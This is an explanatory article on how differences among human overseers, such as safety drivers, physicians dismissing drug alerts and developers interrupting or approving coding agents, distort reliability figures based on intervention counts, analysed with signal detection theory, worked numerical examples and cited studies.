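# How differences between human overseers distort measures of AI system reliability

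## What a record of human interventions measures

Many AI systems operate under the supervision of a person who can intervene. A safety driver sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, a physician reads a prescribing program's warnings before signing an order, and a programmer watches an AI agent carry out a task by running commands and editing files on its own. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of human supervision for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when its risks call for action.

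Human interventions usually leave a record, which companies, hospitals and regulators use to calculate figures such as takeovers per mile, the share of alerts overridden, and interruptions per hundred turns of conversation with an agent. Overseers differ a good deal, and these figures reflect those differences as well as the system's behaviour, so they don't measure the AI's reliability alone.

### Three entries in three logs

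A safety driver may take over when a test car meets a traffic pattern the driver has never seen it handle and doubts it can manage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) lists takeovers of this kind among the unnecessary ones. The record alone cannot show whether a particular takeover was unnecessary, because the driver took over before the car had completed the manoeuvre.

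The second entry comes from a hospital of the University of California, San Francisco, in 2013. The ordering software defaulted to milligrams per kilogram of body weight when the order needed milligrams, which turned one antibiotic pill into 38½. The software issued an overdose alert. According to the physician Robert Wachter's account in the magazine EyeWorld, the admitting doctor had a long task list, took the alert for another meaningless pop-up and clicked out of it. The hospital gave the 16-year-old patient 39 pills, as UCSF (2015) acknowledges. Hours later the patient had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016).

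An example of the third comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. A user asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project, but the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

A simple count records all three cases as a person overruling a machine. But the car may have been about to do the right thing, the alert was correct and the doctor was wrong, and the agent had made a mistake. Each entry also depends on the overseer as well as the system, because a particular person has to see what the system does, judge it and act. A bolder driver might have let the car go on, a less hurried doctor might have read the alert, and a developer busy in another window might have come back to find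 the installation finished.

### Four outcomes, and what a log keeps of them

An *overseer* is a person who watches an AI system and can stop, correct or override it, and an *intervention* is any such act. A *fault* is system behaviour that needed an intervention, whether or not the overseer intervened. Whether behaviour needs an intervention depends on a standard that somebody has to choose. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) makes this point about unfair outputs, which an overseer can detect only relative to some standard of fairness. The same applies to an uncomfortable lane change.

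Each occasion (a mile of driving, an alert, a turn of an agent's work) has four possible outcomes, because the system may or may not commit a fault and the overseer may or may not intervene.

| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer does not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **System commits a fault** | Needed intervention | Missed fault |
| **System commits no fault** | Needless intervention | Correct inaction |

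Three rates summarise the table. The *fault rate*, φ, is the share of occasions on which the system commits a fault. It is the only one of the three that describes the system alone, and it is what most readers of the statistics want to know. The *hit rate*, h, is the share of faults on which a given overseer intervenes. The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of fault-free occasions on which that overseer intervenes anyway.

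The interrupted agent belongs in the top left cell. The doctor's override belongs in the bottom left because the alert was right, and it shows that a "needless" intervention can still cause harm. As examples of missed faults, Zhao and colleagues describe dangerous situations that neither the car nor its driver recognises and that end safely only by luck.

A typical takeover log records the events in the left-hand column without separating its two cells. It records the right-hand column only as mileage, also without separating the cells, so a missed fault stands out from the uneventful miles only if something like a crash follows. The left-hand column can also combine different kinds of events. California's definition of a disengagement, quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), covers both failures that the technology detects and takeovers that the driver must make for safety. The paper also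 describes a survey that test staff at the chipmaker Nvidia fill in after every disengagement, giving the reasons for it and rating the comfort of the ride. Because only a disengagement triggers the survey, it misses faults that nobody noticed.

Agent logs can also miss faults when users abandon the agent's work. A developer's session enters the SWE-chat collection when the developer commits the resulting work to a public repository, so a user who abandons the output altogether may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues calculate how this could affect their average session rating of 73.2 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of the true total and each deserved a zero, the average would be 65.9; at 30%, it would be 51.2.

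Alert logs contain more information because the software records each alert whether or not the clinician accepts it, and a reviewer can later check the patient's file. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, went further and assessed both the alert and the physician's response, covering every combination of the two. But alert logs still omit dangerous orders for which the software raised no alert.

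The reasons overseers give can sometimes help separate needed interventions from needless ones. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists a patient's having tolerated the drug before as a common reason for overriding a drug alert, and a reviewer can check that. But overseers often record little that a reviewer can use. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, clinicians selected no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts, and 68% of the few free-text explanations were random keystrokes such as "Gjgfh".

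*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) classified 500,000 interruptions of the coding agent Claude Code. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Another 19% had little to do with any fault, because the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. The percentages are rough because Claude itself did the classifying, but an interruption count includes many events that are not judgments of the agent's performance.

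### Threshold and skill

Two overseers of the same system can produce different records because one is better at telling faults from harmless behaviour, or because one steps in on weaker evidence. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations, and Gaube and colleagues treat the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task.

The theory starts from the idea that evidence is noisy. Each occasion gives the overseer some impression of danger. Faults give stronger impressions on average, but the ranges overlap: a harmless swerve can look alarming, and a serious fault can look like nothing much. The overseer intervenes whenever the impression passes a certain strength. That strength is the *threshold*, and a cautious overseer has a low one. *Detection skill* is how well the overseer tells faults from harmless behaviour, whatever the threshold. In the simplest version of the theory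 the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for faults and one for everything else, and skill is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Both quantities follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ [z(h) + z(f)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") measures skill, c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A negative c means the overseer intervenes readily.

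*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) gives an example that applies well to overseers. Two people take a memory test with 25 faces they have studied and 25 new ones. The first recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. For the second, the figures are 98% and 50%. The first person therefore answers 84% of the test correctly and the second 74%. Yet d′ is 2.0 for both, so their memories are equally good. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first and −1 for the second.

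If these two people were safety drivers in identical cars, the second would take over on half of all fault-free occasions and the first on about one in six. The full intervention rate is φh + (1 − φ)f, the needed interventions plus the needless ones, so where faults are rare the second driver's car would appear to need rescuing roughly three times as often. That does not make the second driver worse, because that driver misses only 2% of faults while the first misses 16%, and many people would choose the second driver on a road with pedestrians. As Wixted remarked about memory, the theory does not specify how strong the evidence should be before a person acts on it.

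Both formulas need both rates, and calculating either rate requires knowing which occasions were faults. Wixted imagines a test made up only of faces the participant has studied. Someone who answers "yes" to all of them may have a perfect memory, or may be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies this point to tests of how well people check AI-generated work. A test that scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so the designer has to include true but surprising statements alongside the errors and count how many the candidate wrongly changes. On a road or in a hospital ward, nobody has marked in advance which occasions are faults.

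Overall performance can also hide a person's threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares decision aids that recommend an answer with aids built around hypotheses, and finds that the latter leave people's thresholds close to what they are without AI. The interface can therefore affect the threshold.

Skill also depends partly on the overseer's circumstances. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can respond only to cues the system provides, and that one who notices a problem may lack the authority, time or willingness to act. A low hit rate might therefore reflect poor perception, a bad dashboard or constraints on acting. The equal bell curves are also an idealisation, and Wixted notes that real data often depart from them. For interpreting a log, the broad distinction between skill and readiness to intervene is more reliable than the exact value of d′.

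Overseers differ in four ways that recur in the evidence. *Caution* is a readiness to intervene on weak evidence. *Familiarity* is the overseer's experience with the system and the task, including a sense of where the system tends to fail. *Attention* is the share of time and mental effort the overseer gives to watching. *Trust* is the overseer's expectation that the system will behave well if left alone.

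Cautious overseers have a low threshold for intervening, while inattention mostly reduces an overseer's skill at telling when intervention is needed. Familiarity and trust can affect both. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021) attributes more than 80% of the disengagements it analysed to test drivers who felt uncomfortable or who took over as a precaution because they did not trust the car enough. These traits also change over time. Zhao and colleagues argue that as a driving system improves, its drivers are likely to lose some awareness of the situation and to become slower to believe that they are needed. Takeovers then fall both because the system needs fewer of them and because drivers are less likely to step in when they should.

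### Takeovers, overrides and approvals

Whether a high count makes an AI system look good or bad depends on the field. A takeover rejects what the AI is doing and an override rejects what it advises, so many takeovers make a car look bad. When a developer clicks to let an agent run a command, that approval accepts what the agent proposes, so many approvals make the agent look good. The intervention in that case is a refusal to approve.

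In all three cases, the careless response is the one that lets the work continue, but its effect on how reliable the system looks varies. A driver who stops watching takes over less often, which makes the car look better, and a developer who stops reading approves more, which makes the agent look better. But a doctor who stops reading alerts dismisses more of them, as in San Francisco, which makes the alerts look worse than they are.

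Such approvals appear to be common. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Acceptance of finished code is also hard to interpret. In SWE-chat, 65.0% of agent-written code survived in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% where human and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues leave open whether the agents did better work in the first group or the users reviewed it less carefully.

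### The system alone, or the system with its overseer

How to treat differences between overseers depends on what one wants to know. An engineer choosing between two versions of a driving program needs to know φ, the fault rate of the AI alone, as does a company deciding whether to remove the safety driver from the car. For them the overseer is a *confound*, a factor that affects the measured figure and differs between the things being compared, so that its effect is mistaken for a difference between them. If nervous recruits test the old version and veterans test the new one, takeovers may fall even if both versions have the same fault rate.

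Wu and colleagues give a first hint that the differences between overseers are not small. They asked developers how much autonomy they grant their agents in each of 11 activities, from planning to testing. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variance in the answers, differences between activities accounted for 2.1%, and neither accounted for the remaining 70.3%. The answers are self-reports about autonomy, not counts of interventions.

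A hospital may instead want to know how much harm reaches patients when software and physicians work together. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and the European Data Protection Supervisor likewise looks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes (EDPS (2025)). On this view, h and f are part of what is being measured, so removing their effect would leave out part of the answer. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues describe is that human and AI together do better than either does alone, which requires an overseer who corrects errors and leaves good output unchanged.

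In the San Francisco case, whether the system worked depends on what counts as the system. The alert itself worked, but the ordering software as a whole did not, because its default setting helped create the overdose. Wachter calls the digital system partly the perpetrator. The software and staff together failed badly. Anyone quoting a figure for "the system" has to say which of these it covers.

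Even for the car and driver as a pair, the raw count of interventions is a poor measure of safety. The jumpy driver and his car may be very safe despite many takeovers, while a bad car whose driver is asleep will have none. The measure should instead count the harm from missed faults and from needless interventions. The result holds for the overseers who took part, but may not hold for others. A car may have a low accident rate for years with trained test drivers, and that rate may still be a poor guide to how the car will do with owners who lack their training.

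## How differences between overseers distort a reliability figure

Researchers sometimes treat the frequency of takeovers as a direct indicator of a self-driving system's reliability. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) does so with California's test records, on the grounds that a car leaves autonomous mode when the software or the driver judges it unsafe to continue. But drivers judge safety differently, so the figure can change when only the driver changes.

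### The intervention rate

The intervention rate, r, is the sum of an overseer's needed and needless interventions as a share of all occasions. It depends on the fault rate φ, the hit rate h and the false-alarm rate f:

r = φh + (1 − φ)f

This formula comes from the study of imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the method built on it to Rogan and Gladen, who in 1978 wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that is sometimes wrong. A sick person who tests positive corresponds to a fault the overseer stops, and a healthy person who tests positive corresponds to a needless intervention.

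Suppose a system commits a fault on one occasion in a thousand (φ = 0.001) and has two overseers. The cautious overseer stops 97% of faults and intervenes on 0.4% of harmless occasions. The relaxed overseer stops 60% of faults and intervenes on 0.02% of harmless occasions.

| Over a million occasions | Cautious overseer | Relaxed overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped | 970 | 600 |
| Faults missed | 30 | 400 |
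| Needless interventions | 3,996 | 200 |
| All interventions | 4,966 | 800 |
| Intervention rate, r | 0.00497 | 0.00080 |

The same system looks six times as troublesome under the cautious overseer as under the relaxed one. But it is much safer under the cautious overseer, because the relaxed one misses 13 times as many faults.

Most of the gap comes from the overseers' different thresholds. They also differ in detection skill, with a d′ of about 4.5 for the cautious overseer and 3.8 for the relaxed one. But if the relaxed overseer had the cautious one's skill and kept their own low false-alarm rate, their hit rate would rise to about 84% and their intervention rate to 0.00104, and the gap would still be nearly fivefold.

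The relaxed overseer's figure is also close to the true fault rate of 0.001, but only because 400 missed faults happen to partly offset 200 needless interventions. We can learn very little from a low count when the overseer misses a lot. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an automated checker, rather than a person, monitored AI agents that carry out transactions for users. The checker caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns, and in one part of the study it flagged nothing. No statistical correction can recover the true fault rate from that count of zero.

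### A better system with a worse score

Suppose that System B commits half as many faults (φ = 0.0005) as the system in the table, System A. The intervention rate is 0.00448 when the cautious overseer watches B and 0.00080 when the relaxed overseer watches A, so B looks more than five times worse even though it is the better system.

Rearranging the formula shows why:

r = f + φ(h − f)

The overseer's false-alarm rate adds a fixed amount to the score whatever the system does, and the system's faults add to that. If one overseer watches both systems and has the same hit and false-alarm rates with each, the fixed amount cancels when we subtract one score from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models in drug discovery, derives this cancellation for classification errors in general. Under the cautious overseer, the scores of A and B would differ by 0.00048, very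 near the true difference of 0.0005. With a different overseer for each system, the fixed amounts don't cancel, because they differ by 0.0038, almost four times A's fault rate.

Using the same overseer for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because an overseer's error rate can depend on which system is being watched. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this among language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades from two judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect, they scored 0.09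 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. These judges were programs, but a safety driver might likewise find one car's braking easier to read than another's.

### The floor under the rate

The fixed rate of needless interventions can also hide improvements in the system. If engineers cut System A's faults tenfold, to one in ten thousand, and the cautious overseer works exactly as before, the intervention rate falls by only about 17.5%, from 0.00497 to 0.00410. Even a perfect system would score 0.00400, since the needless interventions would continue.

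| Fault rate, φ | Rate under the cautious overseer | Rate under the relaxed overseer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1006 | 0.0602 | 1.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.0137 | 0.0062 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.00497 | 0.00080 | 6.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00410 | 0.00026 | 15.8 |
| 0 | 0.00400 | 0.00020 | 20 |

Differences between overseers distort reliability figures more as systems improve. With a poor system, two overseers' figures differ mainly because their hit rates differ, and that difference is limited when both people catch most faults. With a very good system, almost all the faults they report are false alarms, and one careful person can easily raise twenty times as many of those as another.

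The table makes the generous assumption that h and f stay constant as the system improves. Zhao and colleagues point out that a safety driver's chance of acting successfully depends on the kinds of failure the software produces, which change as the software develops. Hit rates may also fall simply because faults have become rare, an effect that controlled experiments can test.

A recent road test gives some idea of a floor in practice. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) drove a prototype van with open-source driving software for 236 km and recorded 30 takeovers, about one every 8 km. An expert reviewed the logs and judged six of them unnecessary. In five of these, the van was approaching an object it had already detected, and in the sixth, the stop line at a traffic light. If engineers had fixed every other problem and the safety drivers had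 kept intervening as before, the van would still have recorded a takeover about every 39 km. Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the six judgments are somewhat subjective.

The same effect could be large in public figures. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in California's 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them out of an abundance of caution. Most of the recorded disengagements were therefore decisions by people. Many of those takeovers were surely necessary, so 86% is not an estimate of the false alarms.

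### Uneven assignment of overseers

An uneven mix of cautious and relaxed overseers distorts a comparison between two systems, even when both systems have some of each. Suppose two systems both have a fault rate of 0.001, and cautious overseers handle 60% of the occasions with the first system and 40% with the second, while relaxed overseers handle the rest. The intervention rates are then 0.00330 and 0.00247, so the first system looks a third worse. With a split of 80% and 20%, its intervention rate is two and a half times as high as the second system's. Driving more miles with the same mix of overseers makes the results more stable but does not correct the error.

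Ordinary management decisions can produce an uneven mix of overseers. A hospital, for instance, may test a new alert program on the ward whose staff volunteered for it. Instructions also affect the figure, since a firm that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will record more takeovers than one that tells them to wait and see. If the log identifies the overseer, regression can adjust for some of these differences.

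Reporting rules can widen the gap further. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that drivers may differ in their tendency to take over, and that some manufacturers do not report manual takeovers they consider unnecessary. If a manufacturer left out exactly the unnecessary ones, the cautious overseer's rate would fall from 4,966 interventions per million occasions to 970. Two companies with identical cars and drivers could therefore publish rates that differ fivefold.

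### Drift that passes for progress

A reliability figure can also change when the overseers stay the same, because people get used to a system. *Safety Case Templates* warns that drivers may take over less often as they come to trust a vehicle, even if the vehicle has not changed. It reports that the lowest rate achieved by any manufacturer in California fell from 195 takeovers per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019, but these totals don't show how much of the fall was due to better cars. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) also finds a declining trend despite longer distances, and suggests that better technology may be the reason. It cautions that manufacturers collect data differently and test under different conditions. Drivers' growing familiarity with the vehicles could also explain some of the decline.

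As overseers become familiar with a system, they may judge it better or become less vigilant, and either change can lower the intervention rate by the same amount. Suppose the cautious overseer learns which odd manoeuvres are harmless, so that the false-alarm rate halves to 0.002 while the hit rate stays at 97%. The intervention rate on System A drops by 40%, to 0.00297. If the overseer instead becomes complacent, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.00237, the intervention rate drops to the same figure. A chart of interventions over time would look the same in both cases, but the overseer still misses 30 faults in a million occasions in the first case and misses 400 in the second.

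A large drop in the intervention rate can indicate that the overseer has changed. If the cautious overseer's behaviour stays constant, no improvement in System A can lower the rate by more than 19.5%, because it can't fall below 0.004. A drop of 40% must therefore come at least partly from the overseer. This check requires the overseer's false-alarm rate, which a takeover log doesn't contain.

How much overseers' behavior changes with experience is an open question. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, cite earlier reports that vigilance declines and trust changes with repeated use of driver assistance, and they followed 45 people through five simulator drives each to measure such changes. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* observed people for six to eight weeks with cars that steer and control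 their own speed under supervision. It found no significant change in how often drivers used the automation or how soon they switched it back on after a disengagement. The drivers' threshold for intervening may still have shifted, but the steady use is evidence against assuming that every habit loosens within weeks.

### False precision

A log of thousands of takeovers may amount to a very small sample if a handful of people produced them all, because interventions by the same person tend to be alike. Someone who takes over early at one junction will probably do so at the next.

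The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this likeness. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

Here each group is one overseer's record. If ρ is 0, knowing who was watching tells us nothing about an occasion, and if ρ is 1, every occasion with the same overseer turns out alike. The *design effect* then gives the factor by which the grouping inflates the variance of an average, with m as the number of observations per overseer:

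design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

In Anglin's example, a program classifies texts, and texts by the same person tend to resemble each other. Suppose the program is right 90% of the time, ρ is 0.1, and a researcher checks 400 texts. With ten texts from each of 40 people, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points. With 50 texts from each of eight people, it is 9.3 points, more than twice as large for the same number of texts.

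Naturalistic driving data have this structure. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, about 45 per driver. If ρ were 0.1 for some feature of these takeovers, the design effect would be about 5.4, and the data would carry as much information about that feature as about 3,000 independent takeovers. Wang and Zhou account for the grouping when they test their models by never putting the same driver in both the training data and the test data.

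When reliability is measured by interventions per mile, even a tiny ρ can badly distort the figure. Suppose a company draws ten safety drivers at random from a large pool in which drivers' true takeover rates have a *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.8. That spread is wide but not absurd, since a pool split evenly between drivers like the cautious overseer and drivers like the relaxed one would have a coefficient of 0.72. The average rate of the ten drivers typically differs from the pool average by 0.8/√10, or about 25%. Driving more miles with the same ten people can't reduce this error, because it only gives a more precise measurement of those ten.

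Suppose the pool averages three takeovers per thousand miles, and each of the ten drivers covers 10,000 miles. The company then has about 300 takeovers, and the usual formula for independent events gives a relative error of about 6%. The real error is about 26%. Whether a takeover happens on any particular mile is mostly chance, so ρ is only about 0.002, but m, the number of miles per driver, is 10,000, which makes the design effect about 20. If the ten drivers cover ten times as many miles, the usual formula gives an error of 2%, but the real error only falls to 25%. Spreading the same miles over 100 drivers would bring it down to about 8%.

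*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives a limit on how much one person's record can contribute. Observations from a single group can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are. At a ρ of 0.1, the limit is ten.

Readers can seldom make the correction from published safety results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, finds that almost no disclosure gives ρ or the effective sample size. It also states that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial. A real repetition starts over with a different operator or a new random seed.

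All this assumes that the figure is meant to hold for other overseers. If the same ten drivers will always supervise the cars, their average is the right one to use and the 25% doesn't apply, although their average still mixes the car's faults with their own habits.

### The unseen outcome

When a driver takes the wheel, nobody finds out what the car would have done next. Statisticians call this the problem of *selective labels*, where an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be observed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to an older problem in medicine, where estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong because only some patients later have the definitive examination. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a decision process with data that the same process produced.

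Counting only the faults that occur when the overseer doesn't intervene also gives a figure that depends on the overseer. With System A, the cautious overseer leaves 30 faults among 995,034 uninterrupted occasions, a rate of 0.00003. The relaxed overseer leaves 400 among 999,200, a rate of 0.0004. By this measure the system looks 13 times worse under the relaxed overseer, whereas the count of interventions made it look six times better. A car can therefore look more reliable under one overseer by its takeover count and less reliable by its accident count. Both fault rates are well below the true rate of 0.001, because the overseers' interventions removed most of the faults from the count.

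Simulation can help estimate what would have happened without a takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company reconstructs each disengagement from the recorded movements of the car and everyone around it, then simulates the next few seconds as if the driver had not stepped in. According to *Safety Case Templates*, such simulations suggest that about one in five of the manual takeovers Waymo reported would otherwise have ended in a collision. The other four may still have been necessary, since a driver may need to take over even when no crash would follow. Seegert and colleagues' van, for example, had to be stopped from breaking traffic rules and got stuck behind parked cars. The simulation also relies on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and because it starts from a takeover, it leaves out every fault that the driver missed.

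Which outcomes go unobserved differs by field. A developer who blocks an agent's command never learns whether it was harmless. When a doctor heeds a drug alert, nobody learns what the original order would have done, but if the doctor overrides the alert, the order goes ahead and the patient's file may show the result.

### When the distortion is small

Differences between overseers have little effect on the recorded rate when faults are frequent and obvious. Suppose a prototype commits a fault on one occasion in ten, and the faults are so obvious that the cautious overseer stops 97% of them and the relaxed one 95%. If their false-alarm rates are unchanged, the two overseers record rates of 0.101 and 0.095, only about 6% apart. Raw counts are adequate here because false alarms are few compared with faults and the hit rates are nearly equal.

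When faults are rarer, randomly assigning many overseers helps because it spreads the cautious people fairly evenly between the systems. With a coefficient of variation of 0.8 and only ten drivers for each system, the ratio of the two takeover rates has a relative error of roughly 36%, which could easily hide a real improvement of a third. With 100 drivers for each system, the error is about 11%. Having every driver test both systems removes much of this noise, as long as each driver's error rate is similar with both.

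The design effect also disappears when no group contributes many judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* examines votes from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and finds that accounting for similarity between votes on the same prompt barely changes the margin of error, because few prompts recur. This result applies only to grouping by prompt, and the votes of a person who votes many times could still form a group.

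None of these measures removes the floor. If overseers are assigned at random from a pool split evenly between cautious and relaxed, a tenfold cut in the fault rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001, lowers the average intervention rate by only 24%, from 0.00288 to 0.00218. The comparison ranks the two systems correctly but greatly understates the improvement, unless someone also estimates h and f and solves the formula for φ.

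## Controlled experiments on caution, familiarity, attention and trust

Field logs can't cleanly show how much hit rates and false-alarm rates differ between overseers, because drivers encounter different roads and software versions. In an experiment, researchers can keep the system's behaviour the same and vary only the person. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, for example, a simulated car replayed the recorded path of one practised driver, and participants supervised it and took over when they felt ready. Most of the relevant experiments concern cars like this one.

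### Trust

Trust is fairly easy to manipulate. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 42 university students into two groups. One group began by watching ten videos in which a self-driving car handled a difficult scene safely, and the other watched ten in which it failed. Both then watched 20 more videos, in which the car failed once, four times or six times, depending on the session. Each video paused for nine seconds before the outcome, and the students said whether they would take over.

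Students who first saw the car succeed ten times were more likely to choose correctly, leaving the car alone before a success and taking over before a failure. The published test statistic implies that the opening videos explain about 18% of the variance in this score between students. The car's accuracy, which ranged from 70% to 95%, had no detectable effect on the score. At 95% accuracy, the car fails in only one of 20 videos, so the distrustful group's lower score at that level probably comes mainly from needless takeovers.

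The questionnaires showed the reverse pattern. Stated trust closely followed the car's accuracy, and the opening videos had no significant overall effect on it. Asking overseers how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor way to predict when they will step in.

Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022), in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, ran two simulator studies with 100 people in total. They varied the car's reliability in an opening phase to raise or lower trust, then had the car brake hard. People were more likely to take over unasked when they trusted the car less and when they were closer in time to the vehicle ahead. The result held in the second study, which corrected weaknesses in how the first had induced trust. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023), in *Do you trust me?*, report that drivers in this research intervened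 in 15.7 to 25.5% of the braking manoeuvres. Because the car was already braking, distrustful drivers may add unnecessary takeovers to a log.

What drivers are told about an automated car can change when they take control. Before a 17-minute simulator drive, experimenters gave 40 people information that either promoted or lowered trust in the car. In the one emergency, where drivers had to act to avoid a collision, the trusting group took control an average of 1.15 seconds later. Six of its members crashed, compared with none in the other group. But in two harmless situations, where taking over was optional, the trusting group's odds of doing so were 3.65 and 5 times higher. This conflicts with the result from Becker and colleagues, so trust doesn't reduce interventions in every situation. Counting optional takeovers would have made the car look less reliable in the trusting group, although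 that group crashed more often in the emergency.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, measured trust instead of inducing it. They divided 48 drivers into a more trusting and a less trusting group at the average score on a trust questionnaire. For half an hour the drivers watched videos on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself, and they had to brake whenever a picture of a pedestrian appeared. The more trusting group responded less accurately and more slowly. Trust explained about 17% of the variance in accuracy and 12% in reaction time, after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. But the type of video, a variety show or the news, explained 13% of the variance in accuracy and 15.5% in reaction time, and the two trust groups no longer differed in the last ten minutes. Because the study did not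 assign drivers their level of trust, another trait that correlates with trust could also explain the gap.

### Familiarity

The evidence on familiarity mostly concerns how fast people take over from automation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, consider it relatively clear that drivers with more experience of automation take over sooner. Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, cite comparisons in which experienced drivers took over better than novices but no faster. The two accounts may be about different kinds of experience. Schnebelen and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people who had practised takeovers regained control sooner, and such practice differs from years of driving.

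*Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (Ansar and Farooq, 2024) recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people. Those who had made such takeovers before and knew automated vehicles were less likely to respond "unsafely" when the car asked them to take over. A response counted as unsafe if it took longer than 3.55 seconds, the average reaction time in the experiment multiplied by 1.35 to allow for surprise. An "unsafe" response was therefore slower than a typical driver's, but not necessarily likely to cause a crash.

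Britten and colleagues tested whether people intervene. They recruited 36 people aged 30 to 75, who spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself while an experimenter steered from the back seat. On a test track, the car then came upon a cardboard box and braked or swerved to avoid it. Of the 34 people with usable video, 11 reached for the controls and only two intervened. The car did not need help, so both interventions were false alarms in the terms used here.

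Britten and colleagues conclude that a couple of hours was enough for most people to trust the car. But the experiment had no group without those two hours, so we can't tell whether familiarity kept the number down. The manoeuvres were also gentler than those in the simulator studies by Becker and colleagues. The car was about 1.5 seconds from the box when it began to react, whereas the simulator drivers had at most 0.31 seconds. With only two out of 34, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 20%, which overlaps the simulator figures.

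### Attention and rare faults

The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare and unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites work by Mackworth, Parasuraman and others on this effect, and distinguishes it from *complacency*, which Parasuraman and colleagues described in operators of highly reliable machines. A complacent operator checks the machine less often than the job requires and so misses failures or reacts too late.

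Complacency depends on how reliable the machine has been as well as on the person. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the automation's reliability. People detected more of its failures when it failed more often, but even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. Both experts and novices become complacent, so hiring experienced overseers doesn't remove the problem.

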